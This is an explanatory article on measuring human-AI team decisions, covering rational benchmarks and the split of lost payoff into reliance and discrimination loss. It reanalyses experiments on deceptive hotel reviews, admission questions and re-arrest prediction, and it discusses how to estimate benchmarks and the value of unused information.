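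The biased cards changed what people knew as well as how well the AI's confidence matched theirs, so the 15 points can't all be credited to alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because it saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group's, but with AI confidence realigned by multicalibration. This group chose the best guess about 2 points more often than the least aligned group, and the evidence was strong only for people whose first guess had already been the best one.

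Alignment may matter more over many decisions, because it makes the best rule easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that under perfect alignment the best rule is a threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of the person's confidence. With three levels of human confidence and 100 of AI confidence, a person has three thresholds to learn, but without alignment she may have to learn the best decision for each of the 300 combinations.

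*Regret* is the payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B values of AI confidence, regret without alignment can grow at least in proportion to √(H·B·T). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to the order of √(H·T·log T), however many values the AI's confidence can take. Both results assume that the person finds out the truth after every decision, whichever way she decided, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn whether there was a tumour.

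## Splitting a team's loss into recoverable and unrecoverable parts

If a doctor working with a classifier gets 75% of scans right when she could have gotten 85% right from the same signals, she has lost 10 recoverable points. The gap alone doesn't show whether she trusts the classifier too little in general or follows it as often as she should but on the wrong scans. A hospital could correct her general level of trust by telling her how accurate the classifier is. To better judge which scans to follow it on, she needs information that differs from one scan to the next.

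### Why "follow the AI when it is right" is a poor standard

Many researchers judge reliance by outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also considers the person's first answer, so someone over-relies if she was right at first but switched to the AI's wrong answer. Both definitions depend on which answers were correct, so even the ideal referee who saw both confidence reports would be counted as making 720 errors.

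Guo and colleagues point out that the standard can also produce contradictory diagnoses. If people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet in several such experiments, researchers who sorted the errors by outcome found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

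The sure/unsure example shows the same contradiction. Suppose the doctor follows the classifier in a randomly chosen 74% of their 3,040 disagreements. She accepts 829 wrong labels and rejects 499 right ones, so judged by outcomes, her main fault is over-reliance. But she scores 77.4%, and she would have scored 80% by always following the classifier. The wrong labels she accepts outnumber the right ones she rejects only because she accepts far more labels than she rejects.

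Sorting by outcome also treats close calls and obvious mistakes alike, because the doctor gets the same mark for under-reliance whenever they overrule a classifier that turns out to be right. When the classifier's confidence is high and the doctor's is low, the classifier is right in 94% of their disagreements, so overruling it on 100 such scans gives 88 fewer correct answers on average than following it. When both have low confidence, the classifier is right in 60% of disagreements, and overruling it on 100 scans gives only 21 fewer.

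### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Older research on advice from other people usually measured only how often people accepted it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. Guo and colleagues also start from a rate of acceptance, but they count only the cases where the two parties disagree, because a final answer that matches both shows nothing about whom the person followed. The *reliance level* is

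γ = P(final answer = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ),

where yᴬᴵ is the AI's answer and yᴴ is the human's. The *appropriate reliance level* is the reliance level of the ideal decision-maker. Someone above it over-relies on the AI, and someone below it under-relies.

In the example with both confidence reports, the ideal decision-maker follows the classifier except on the 790 disagreements where the doctor is sure and the classifier is not. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 2,250 of 3,040 disagreements, or 74%. If the decision-maker saw only the two answers, it would be 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes users who accept everything from a highly accurate system as merely complying with it. By Guo and colleagues' definition, such users rely on it appropriately if their signals give them no reason to reject any of its answers.

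The distance from the appropriate level can be a misleading measure of harm. If the human and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would earn the same score, and a person at 20% would lose nothing compared with one at 80%. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the harm in payoff. They define the *mis-reliant benchmark* as the best score available to a decision-maker who is held to a given reliance level:

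Rᵐ(γ) = max over rules a(·) with reliance level γ of E[S(yᵃ⁽ᵛ⁾, y)].

To find it, a researcher ranks the disagreements by how much the AI's expected payoff exceeds the human's, then follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota is full. If B is the person's actual score and R is the rational benchmark, then

reliance loss = R − Rᵐ(γ),

discrimination loss = Rᵐ(γ) − B.

The person's *reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and her *discrimination loss* from following it on the wrong cases.

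Suppose the doctor follows the classifier in a random half of the disagreements and scores 75%. An ideal decision-maker with the same quota of 1,520 scans would follow the classifier on the 910 where only the classifier is sure, the 370 where both are sure, and 240 where both are unsure. The ideal decision-maker would score 83.1%, so 1.9 of the doctor's 10 lost points are reliance loss and 8.1 are discrimination loss.

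| Doctor's rule in disagreements | Reliance level | Score | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 74% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the classifier in a random 74% | 74% | 77.4% | 85% | 0 | 7.6 |
| Follows the classifier in a random 50% | 50% | 75% | 83.1% | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Always follows the classifier | 100% | 80% | 80% | 5 | 0 |
| Never follows the classifier | 0% | 70% | 70% | 15 | 0 |

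In the last two rows, the doctor has no discrimination loss even though she doesn't distinguish between scans. When she copies the classifier on every scan or on none, only one choice of scans is possible, so she can't choose badly.

The result also depends on whether a researcher calculates the losses for each person or for the whole group. If one doctor always follows the classifier and another never does, together they follow it in half of the disagreements and score 75%, the same as the doctor who chooses at random. If the researcher pools their answers, most of their loss appears to be discrimination loss. If the researcher calculates the losses separately, they average 10 points of reliance loss and no discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues avoid this mistake by holding the ideal decision-maker to each participant's own reliance level.

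They also divide both losses by the value of rational complementation, Δ. The resulting shares are hard to interpret when Δ is small. In the example, Δ is 5 points, so the 7.6 points lost by the doctor who follows a random 74% are 152% of Δ. If she had no confidence reports, Δ would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

### What no decision rule can recover

Reliance loss and discrimination loss both start from the benchmark, so neither includes the 15 points between 85% and a perfect score. This remainder is the *irreducible loss*, the part that no decision rule can recover with the signals available. For the doctor who follows a random half, the full account is

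100 − 75 = 15 (irreducible) + 1.9 (reliance) + 8.1 (discrimination).

Six of the 15 points come from the 480 scans that the doctor and the classifier both get wrong. The other nine are the gap between the benchmark and the oracle bound, and they come from the 720 scans where only one of the two is right and the signals favour the other.

Reducing each part would take a different kind of new information. A finer confidence report could help with the nine points, because it would show more precisely whom to believe when the two parties disagree. It could recover some of the six points only if it gave the decision-maker reason to reject an answer that both parties had given. The existing reports never do, since even when both parties are unsure, their shared answer is right on 715 scans and wrong on 315.

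Like the benchmark, the unrecoverable loss depends on the signals. Without the confidence reports, the unrecoverable loss would be 20 points, and a doctor who always followed the classifier would have no recoverable loss. With the reports, 5 of those 20 points become recoverable, even though the doctor's decisions are the same. A researcher who compares recoverable losses between two interfaces should therefore check that both provide the same signals.

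### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the split to the experiments on hotel reviews and admission questions mentioned earlier, and to a third on re-arrest. They checked their conclusions with the more cautious estimate of the benchmark.

In Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the fake ones. A simple classifier was right on 87% of the test reviews, while people working alone were right on 51.1%, about chance. Each group of 80 people saw a different amount of information from the classifier, and each person judged 20 reviews.

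| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Classifier's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar example reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| Label and the statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that stronger assistance improved people's accuracy and raised their trust, which they measured as how often people's answers matched the classifier's labels. This measure also counts matches that would have happened without the labels. Someone who ignored the labels and guessed would match about half of them, and so would have a trust score of about 50% but a reliance level of zero.

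The rational benchmark had already shown that the human answers could add little in this task. In the reanalysis, the classifier alone beat the mis-reliant benchmark in every condition. Participants accepted too few labels to match the classifier, even if they had chosen perfectly which ones to accept.

The split also distinguished two kinds of help that had looked similar. People who saw the heatmap and people who were told the classifier's accuracy had about the same reliance loss, but the second group had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise the reviews on which the classifier was more likely to be right than they were. This is a little surprising, because the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps it led people to overrule the classifier only when they had a strong reason. Lai and Tan's data partly fit this reading.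 People followed correct labels more often than wrong ones in every group, but the difference was significant only for those who were told the accuracy and, less clearly, for those who saw a heatmap of randomly chosen words.

In the experiment with law-school admission questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI answered 65% of the 20 multiple-choice questions correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly. About 100 people in each condition saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of its top answer, its top two answers, or either one or two answers depending on its confidence. Adding explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing confidence alone. People who saw an explanation of the top answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which the experimenters took as a sign of over-reliance.

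Guo and colleagues found that people in all conditions followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this caused little of their loss. The mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark. Almost all of the loss was discrimination loss, and the explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The more cautious estimate gave the same result.

Over-reliance causes little loss when the extra cases are close calls, and the scan example shows the same for under-reliance. An ideal decision-maker held to a reliance level of 64% instead of 74% would lose only 0.8 points, because she would stop following the classifier on scans where both parties are unsure. At 84% she would lose 1.9 points, because she would have to follow the classifier on scans where the doctor is more likely to be right. In the admission questions, the AI and the people were probably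 about equally likely to be right on the questions just beyond the appropriate level of reliance.

The pattern that the experimenters took as a sign of over-reliance shows only that people followed the AI more, not that they followed it too much. Suppose the doctor goes from following the classifier in a random 50% of disagreements to a random 74%. Her accuracy in disagreements rises from 50% to 74% where the classifier is right and falls from 50% to 26% where it is wrong. Her overall score still improves from 75% to 77.4%.

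Because the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions, Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people predict when the AI will be right. Many popular explanation methods only describe how the AI reached its answer. If the problem were people's overall level of reliance, designers could try to make them more sceptical of the AI.

One weakness of this result is that participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so we don't know what each would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues sample a human answer for each question from the answers people gave to it. A participant who reached the AI's answer independently may appear to have followed the AI if the sampled answer is different. This makes it harder to separate reliance from discrimination, and the same problem affects the hotel-review data.

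In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked lay people to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Of these offenders, 42% had been. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, 531 people each judged 40 profiles. They learned the true outcome for the first 14 and saw a risk tool's prediction for the rest. One group saw the prediction together with the profile. The other group answered first and could then revise, so the study recorded first answers from only half of its design.

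Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of anchoring, which psychologists would expect to keep the people who saw the prediction at once closer to it. The people who answered before seeing the prediction ended up closer to the tool, and the two groups performed almost identically. Participants often predicted a re-arrest even when they put its probability well below 50%. They moved their probabilities towards the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no answers to match it.

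Guo and colleagues reached a different view of the two groups. The rational baseline was slightly higher for the people who saw the prediction at once, so equal scores meant that the people who answered first had done better relative to what was possible. The people who answered first also had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seemed to improve how much people relied on the tool, but not their choice of which cases to rely on it for. This finding is shaky because the wording in the appendix, which repeats the analysis with the cautious estimate, suggests that the people who saw the prediction at once had the lower reliance loss.

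They also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than at answering yes or no, because they scored higher on the same scale. At least part of that difference comes from the scale, which awards 1 minus the squared error. Someone who knows only the re-arrest rate scores 0.76 by reporting 42% every time, but 0.58 by always answering "no". A fairer comparison is between people who had the tool's help and people who did the same task alone. Those with the tool did better on probabilities but only equally well on yes-or-no answers. This supports Fogliato and colleagues' warning that an experimenter can't infer people's decisions by applying a fixed cut-off to their probabilities.

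### A related split for data displays

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had divided up the loss of people who make decisions from charts. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of someone deciding whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Salting loses 10 points if it doesn't freeze, and not salting loses 100 if it does, so salting is the better choice when the chance of freezing is above about 9%. The expected low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

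Someone who sees no forecast should never salt, because the average chance of freezing is 8%, and loses 7.96 points a night. A chart that shows the uncertainty lets an ideal reasoner salt on the two riskier kinds of night, which lowers the loss to 5.69, so the chart is worth 2.27 points. A chart that shows only the expected low is worth nothing, because it looks the same every night.

Wu and colleagues call the value missing from a less informative chart *information loss*. They split the viewer's own shortfall into two parts by imagining an ideal reasoner who sees only the viewer's response, knows how such responses have related to the truth, and chooses the best action. *Belief loss* is the gap between the chart's benchmark and this reasoner's score, and it arises when the viewer responds the same way to charts that call for different decisions. *Optimization loss* is the gap between the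 reasoner's score and the viewer's own, and it arises when the viewer's responses contain information that she hasn't used properly.

Suppose one viewer estimates an 8% chance of freezing every night. Her responses contain no information, so her whole loss of 2.27 points is belief loss. Another viewer estimates 15% on the two safer kinds of night and 30% on the two riskier ones. She always salts, which takes 9.20 points off her score each night and is worse than ignoring the chart. But her responses separate the nights perfectly, so she has no belief loss and an optimization loss of 3.51 points. A clearer chart would not solve her problem because she needs help with calibration.

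This split helped explain a result from a 2021 experiment by Kale and colleagues. Participants saw two distributions of predicted scores for a fantasy sports team, one with a new player and one without, and decided whether to pay for the player. They also estimated how likely the team was to score more with the player, but earned nothing for accurate estimates. Their decisions were much better than their estimates, and Kale and colleagues suggested that people might use different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. Wu and colleagues found that calibrating the estimates removed much of the gap. People had taken most of the relevant information from the charts but had trouble expressing it as a probability.

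They also show that leaving out a baseline can make people's decisions look more impressive than they are. In 2018 Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of bus arrival times and reported that, with the best display, half of people's decisions earned over 95% of the optimal payoff. But someone who ignored the display and always left at the same, well-chosen time would have earned 92%, 90% or 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario.

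Belief loss resembles discrimination loss, but the two splits can classify the same mistakes differently. For example, the doctor who follows the classifier in a random half of the disagreements is right 75% of the time whichever answer she gives, so someone who saw only her final answers could not improve on them. Under Wu and colleagues' split, all 10 of her lost points are therefore belief loss. Guo and colleagues' split also uses her first answer and the classifier's, so it can separate out the 1.9 points that come from her reliance level. Wu and colleagues' split doesn't require a first answer, but it reveals little about yes-or-no decisions because many beliefs lead to the same choice. Wu and colleagues recommend asking people for probabilities as well.

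### Whether people choose a reliance level

The main objection to Guo and colleagues' split is that people decide case by case whether to follow a classifier. Their overall reliance level, such as following it in 74% of disagreements, results from those decisions and is not something they choose. A single bad habit can therefore contribute to both kinds of loss.

Suppose the doctor trusts her own answer whenever she is sure and follows the classifier otherwise. She scores 82.5%. Her only mistake is keeping her own answer in the 370 disagreements where both she and the classifier are sure, when she should defer to it. Her reliance level is then 62%, and an ideal decision-maker held to that level would score 84.0%. Her reliance loss is therefore 1.0 points and her discrimination loss is 1.5 points, though deferring to the classifier in those 370 cases would remove both.

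The measured reliance loss may also suggest the wrong remedy, because the appropriate reliance level is the right target only for someone who chooses the right cases. A supervisor who saw that she under-relied might urge her to follow the classifier more often. If she did so on 370 randomly chosen disagreements where she now trusts herself, her reliance level would reach the appropriate 74% and her reliance loss would disappear, but her score would fall to 81.7%. Conversely, if the doctor who follows a random 74% always followed the classifier instead, her score would rise by 2.6 points even though her reliance loss would rise from 0 to 5 points.

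Guo and colleagues concede that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. The restriction to two answers also makes it hard to define a reliance level for probabilities. For example, a person who thinks the risk is 30%, sees a tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has followed neither estimate.

Still, people's overall reliance does seem to respond to things that reveal nothing about individual cases. Lai and Tan found that people followed the classifier more often when random words in a review were highlighted. People also followed it more often when told it was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on this task, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Experimenters and designers can therefore raise or lower overall reliance, intentionally or not, so it is useful to know how much such a shift could increase the team's loss.

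Before trying to change how much someone relies on an AI, a researcher can look at the disagreements in which that person kept her own answer. If the AI was right in most of them, following it more often would help her even if she chose the extra cases at random. For the doctor who follows a random 74%, the classifier was right in 63% of these disagreements, so she would do better by following it more often. For the doctor who trusts herself whenever she is sure, it was right in only 41%, so she would gain only by learning in which of those cases to follow it.

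## Estimating the benchmark from experimental data

The scan examples started from a complete joint distribution. An ideal decision-maker knows this distribution by definition, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, but a researcher has only the cases in her experiment. If she has too few cases for the signals she uses, she will overestimate the benchmark.

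### What to record

Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method with an invented experiment on re-arrest. Each of 200 people judges 20 defendants' profiles alone, then judges the same 20 with an AI's prediction and one of two kinds of explanation. Every correct answer in the second round earns 50 cents. The experiment produces 4,000 rows of data, each containing the profile, the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the explanation, the final decision and the true outcome. The payment rule turns the answers into payoffs. Each row should also identify the participant, because the mis-reliant benchmark depends on each person's reliance level.

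The baseline and the benchmark don't depend on the final decisions, so a researcher can estimate both after the first round, before anyone sees the AI's answers. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating the ideal decision-maker in advance. A study can't show how well people use a signal if it is too small to distinguish an ideal decision-maker who has the signal from one who doesn't. In the example with both confidence reports, the benchmark is 5 points above the baseline. Even if the researcher already knew the best rule, the estimate of that gap would have a standard error of about 3 points with 100 scans and about 1 point with 1,000.

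Collecting first answers takes more work, because everyone has to do each case twice. In the experiment from their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each, then revise every guess after seeing an AI's prediction.

### Why unique cases inflate the estimate

If the signals take only a few values, the researcher can group the cases by signal, find the party that earned more in each group, and average the payoffs from following that party. This fails when the signals include text or an image, because almost every case then forms its own group.

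Suppose a doctor and a classifier read ten scans and both get the first six right. The table shows the other four.

| Scan | Doctor | Classifier | Truth | Best choice for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | clear | tumour | tumour | classifier |
| 8 | clear | tumour | clear | doctor |
| 9 | tumour | clear | clear | classifier |
| 10 | clear | clear | tumour | either (both wrong) |

If the image is part of the signal, the fitted rule follows whichever of the doctor and the classifier was right on that image. It gets nine of the ten scans right, which is the oracle bound. But the rule is useless for an eleventh scan, because the new image matches none of the ten. If the researcher drops the images and keeps only the two answers, scans 7 and 8 fall into the same group, where the doctor and the classifier are each right once. The rule then gets eight of the ten scans right, the same as the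 classifier alone.

Dropping the images can also leave too little information for a meaningful benchmark. Guo and colleagues kept the review texts when they reanalysed the hotel-review experiment, because the two yes-or-no answers alone gave too few combinations.

Even an irrelevant signal can inflate the estimate. Suppose that in the original pool, with the 80% classifier and the 70% doctor, the researcher also records which waiting room each patient sat in, which has nothing to do with who is right. The true benchmark stays at 80%, but the average estimate depends on how many disagreements she has for each room.

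| Disagreements per room | Estimated benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% |
| 2 | 85.2% |
| 5 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 80.4% |

Adding participants doesn't prevent overfitting if they all judge the same cases. If the 200 people in the re-arrest experiment saw the same 20 profiles, the 4,000 rows would contain only 20 outcomes, and a fitted decision-maker could memorise them. The house-price experiment used 733 houses, so its 5,052 pairs of guesses contain far more information about how signals relate to the truth.

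Economists face the same difficulty when they measure how much of the predictable variation in people's behaviour a theory captures, because they need an estimate of the best possible prediction. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) proposed such a measure in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. In principle, the best predictor is a lookup table of average outcomes for each combination of features, but it can perform badly when data are sparse, so they used machine learning to make the measure practical. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the 2019 measure requires *cross-validation* (fitting on some cases and scoring on the rest) for both the theory's error and the irreducible error.

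### An upper and a lower bound

Guo and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat the rows of the experimental data as the whole joint distribution and find the rule that performs best on them. This estimate is too high on average because that rule does at least as well on those rows as the truly best rule would. When every case is unique, the upper bound is the oracle bound.

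To estimate the lower bound, the researcher turns any texts or images into lists of numbers, then groups similar signals with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters around k centres. She finds which party is better to follow in each cluster. The best rule based on clusters can't beat the benchmark, because clustering discards whatever distinguishes the cases within a cluster.

The estimated benchmark depends on the number of clusters, k. In the example with both confidence reports, putting all the disagreements in one cluster gives 80%. Splitting them by the classifier's confidence gives 82.5%, splitting them by both confidences gives the true benchmark of 85%, and giving every scan its own cluster gives 94%. To choose k, Guo and colleagues randomly split the rows into a training set and a test set. As k grows, the training score rises, but so does the gap between the training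 and test scores. They pick a k that balances a high training score against a small gap.

The lower bound can still be slightly too high. The pseudocode in their appendix scores each cluster's best choice on the same rows that determined it, so some overfitting may remain. Scoring on held-out cases would be safer. The lower bound can also be much too low, because k-means groups signals that look alike, whether or not they favour the same party. For example, it might group hotel reviews by city when the signs of a fake review are in the writing style.

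Suppose a team scores 82% and the bounds on the benchmark are 82.5% and 94%. The team has lost between 0.5 and 12 recoverable percentage points. A conclusion is secure if it holds at both bounds, so Guo and colleagues checked their reanalyses against both.

They measure sampling uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing a random sample of the rows many times and recalculating every quantity each time. The spread of the results gives an interval for each quantity. The bootstrap doesn't correct overfitting, since a unique case is still unique in the new sample, so the interval can be narrow and centred on a number that is too high. Drawing single rows also treats 20 answers from one person as if they came from 20 people. Drawing whole participants, or whole cases if many people judged the same ones, would usually give a wider and more realistic interval.

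### Using a predictive model's probabilities

Clustering discards the differences between cases in the same cluster. Guo and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to predict the truth from the signals, including the human's answer, and treat its probability as the posterior. If the model predicts a 40% chance of a tumour in a scan, the simulated decision-maker orders a biopsy, because 40% is above the one-third threshold set by the payoffs used earlier. The average payoff of these decisions estimates the benchmark. The model can take an X-ray or a written report as input, so the same signals don't have to appear in more than one case.

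This method needs two checks. The researcher has to cross-validate the model, because a flexible model can memorise its training cases. She also has to check its calibration, because the simulated decision-maker takes the probabilities at face value. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from poor calibration. Suppose the researcher could improve the decisions afterwards by replacing every instance of one decision with another, such as ordering a biopsy wherever the rule had sent the patient home. If payoffs range from M₁ to M₂, this could raise the estimated value of a signal by at most

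2 · (M₂ − M₁) · ECE,

where ECE is the model's expected calibration error.

The guarantee doesn't cover information that the model missed, because a perfectly calibrated model may still have learned nothing from the scans.

Guo and colleagues compared three models on chest X-rays, training on 70% of the cases and testing on 30%. The payoff was one minus the squared error. The last column gives each model's estimate of how much the X-rays are worth to someone who would otherwise have no signal.

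| Model | Average payoff | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.841 | 77.1% | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 78.9% | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The largest estimate is over 40% higher than the smallest. Guo and colleagues take the table as evidence that calibration error is a better guide to the quality of the estimate than accuracy or average payoff, since the trees were best calibrated and gave the highest value. But the columns are inconsistent. With this payoff, the value should be the average payoff minus a baseline shared by all three models, so the neural network should have the highest value. The columns may come from different subsets of the data. Held-out payoff seems a better guide than calibration error, because no rule can beat the benchmark on new cases except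 by luck. The rule with the highest held-out payoff therefore gives the tightest lower bound on the benchmark.

### Many people, one "human"

Few participants judge enough cases for researchers to estimate a separate joint distribution for each, so researchers usually pool everyone's answers as if one person had given them. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of scans, and two doctors each read half of the scans. One doctor is right on 90% and the other on 50%, which is no better than guessing. Their pooled answers are right on 70%, so an ideal decision-maker who doesn't know which doctor gave each answer always follows the classifier, and the benchmark is 80%. If she does know, she follows the better doctor on that doctor's half of the scans and the classifier on the rest, and the benchmark rises to 85%.

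The appropriate benchmark depends on what the real decision-maker knows. A doctor who makes the final decision herself has some idea of her own skill, so the pooled benchmark may be too low for her. But estimating each person's skill from 20 cases would introduce new errors, since the measured accuracy of someone who is right 70% of the time typically misses the true figure by about 10 points. A compromise is to start from the group's average and adjust the estimate gradually using each person's answers, as Kerrigan and colleagues did with their imaginary labels.

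Pooling data across people can also produce complementary performance that no individual achieves. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) distinguishes complementarity in a population from complementarity in individuals. Suppose an AI scores 80 alone. One person scores 90 alone and 88 with the AI, and another scores 50 alone and 78 with it. On average, people score 70 alone and 83 with the AI, so the average combined score is higher than either people or the AI achieve alone. But the first person scores higher alone than with the AI, and the AI scores higher alone than the second person does with it.

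If each participant works either alone or with the AI, nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so the paper derives a lower bound on the share of people who do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone. The bound compares how many people in each group beat a chosen score that is at least as high as the AI's own. If 40% of the people working with the AI beat that score and only 25% of those working alone do, the share is at least 15%.

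When several people answer each case, the benchmark can be based on their individual answers or on the majority answer. If three doctors with independent errors are each right on 70% of scans, their majority answer is right on 78%. A benchmark based on the majority answer would be too high for a clinic where one doctor reads each scan.

Repeated labels can help when the truth itself is uncertain. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) discusses using soft labels to estimate the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Soft labels are probabilities for each case, which a researcher can approximate by averaging several people's labels. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a blurry picture a dog, so the best possible guess about a new annotator's label is wrong 30% of the time. A researcher who uses the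 share of minority labels as the error rate gets 0% from one label, 21% on average from three, and 29% on average from ten. With one label, the estimate is zero for the same reason that the fitted decision-maker reached the oracle bound. Repeated labelling can't help with re-arrest, because each defendant has only one outcome.

### What the participants knew

A benchmark estimated from 4,000 rows of data assumes a decision-maker who knows everything that can be learned from those rows, even though the participants may have seen ten examples or none. Hullman and colleagues argue that a researcher can attribute lost payoff to biased decisions only if the participants had enough information for a perfect reasoner to find the best decision. When the joint distribution is too complicated to explain, researchers can show participants a sample of cases with known outcomes, and should then calculate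 the benchmark for an ideal decision-maker who knows only that sample.

If the participants had enough information, researchers can in principle separate four sources of loss. A doctor might misjudge how common tumours are (*prior loss*), misread the classifier's display (*receiver loss*), revise her beliefs too much or too little (*updating loss*), or choose the wrong action given those beliefs (*optimization loss*).

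Of the 39 studies in their review, 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 7 of those did so in every condition. Another 25 did not give enough information in any condition, and 4 reported too little to classify. Only 7 of the 39 studies analysed decisions with the same scoring rule they had used to pay participants. Researchers also often told people a model's accuracy on held-out data and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

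The number of studies that passed depends on judgement calls. Jessica Hullman's blog post on the first draft, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), reported 6 of 35 (17%). The published version, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025), reports 10 of 39 (26%). Most of the studies failed under both counts. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones together. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so the count may not describe current practice.

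Hullman and colleagues argue that participants don't bring their real goals into an experiment, so researchers can't justify leaving out details by saying that people in real life also rely on their own knowledge and goals. They add that vague instructions make the results depend partly on whether participants' prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's. They suggest recording each participant's first answer and treating it as a signal, so that the analysis includes what the participant already knows. By their standard, a randomised experiment with vague instructions can still show that an AI raised accuracy, but not that people without it decided badly.

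Giving people enough information doesn't guarantee a useful experiment. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants win money if their candidate wins a simulated election, and their own votes neither cost anything nor affect the result. No choice is better than another, so the study can't evaluate how well people decide. If voting cost 25 cents, the best decision would always be not to vote, and the share of people who voted would measure only how many had misunderstood the task.

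A reader who had studied clinical deterioration replied to Hullman's post that some decisions don't fit the framework. A doctor on an acute ward can do anything from giving fluids to calling the resuscitation team. If the treatment works, the predicted crisis never happens, and the records look the same as if the patient had never been in danger. A researcher then can't say which action would have been best for that patient, and so has no payoff to use in estimating a benchmark.

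## Measuring information the team has not used

A team's distance from the benchmark measures how much payoff it lost, but not which information it neglected. Guo and colleagues (2025) look for the neglected information by treating the team's decisions as a signal. If a doctor has used a piece of information, her decisions vary with it, so an ideal reasoner who sees only her decisions already gets some of its value. The value the reasoner would gain by also seeing the information itself is the part she has not used.

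### What a signal adds to past decisions

The *information value* of a signal V is the gap between the ideal reasoner's score with V and her score with no signal:

IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅).

If D stands for the decisions of a person, an AI or a team, the *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV) of V is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

Suppose that ten patients make up the whole joint distribution, so nothing needs estimating, and that each right answer earns one point.

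| Patients | Edge of the shadow | Weight loss | Doctor's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ragged | yes | tumour | tumour |
| 2, 3, 4 | ragged | no | tumour | tumour |
| 5 | ragged | no | tumour | clear |
| 6, 7 | smooth | yes | clear | tumour |
| 8, 9, 10 | smooth | no | clear | clear |

Without any signal, the ideal reasoner answers "tumour" every time and gets six patients right. Either the edge or weight loss alone would let her get seven right, so each has an information value of 0.1. The doctor's answers alone also give her seven. Adding the edge to those answers changes nothing, because the doctor already follows it exactly, so its ACIV is zero. Adding weight loss corrects the doctor on patients 6 and 7 and gives nine right answers, an ACIV of 0.2. Only weight loss could therefore improve this doctor's decisions, although the two signals are equally useful on their own.

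ACIV is close to the marginal value that Amin and colleagues define, but it starts from the person's decisions rather than from everything she knows, which nobody can record. ACIV can therefore be positive for information she did use. For example, the payoff might score probabilities while a doctor may only answer "tumour" or "clear". Weight loss can then have a positive ACIV even if she took full account of it, because her answer doesn't show how sure it made her.

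A positive ACIV shows that a better rule exists. In the example, the rule is to answer "tumour" if the edge is ragged or the patient has lost weight. The doctor may still be unable to discover this rule or apply it on a busy day. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) therefore distinguishes what an explanation could add to people's decisions in theory from its *behavioural value*, the change in their actual payoff when they receive it. A researcher can calculate the theoretical gain from recorded cases, but measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment in which some people get the explanation and others don't.

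### The value of a signal on a single case

ACIV is an average over all cases. To find out where a signal matters, Guo and colleagues define an *instance-level* version (ILIV). Take the cases where the signal's true value is v, and let r_v(v′; D) be the ideal reasoner's average payoff on them if she sees the decisions D and is told that the signal is v′. Then

ILIV_v(v′; D) = r_v(v′; D) − r_v(∅; D),

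where ∅ means that she is told nothing about the signal.

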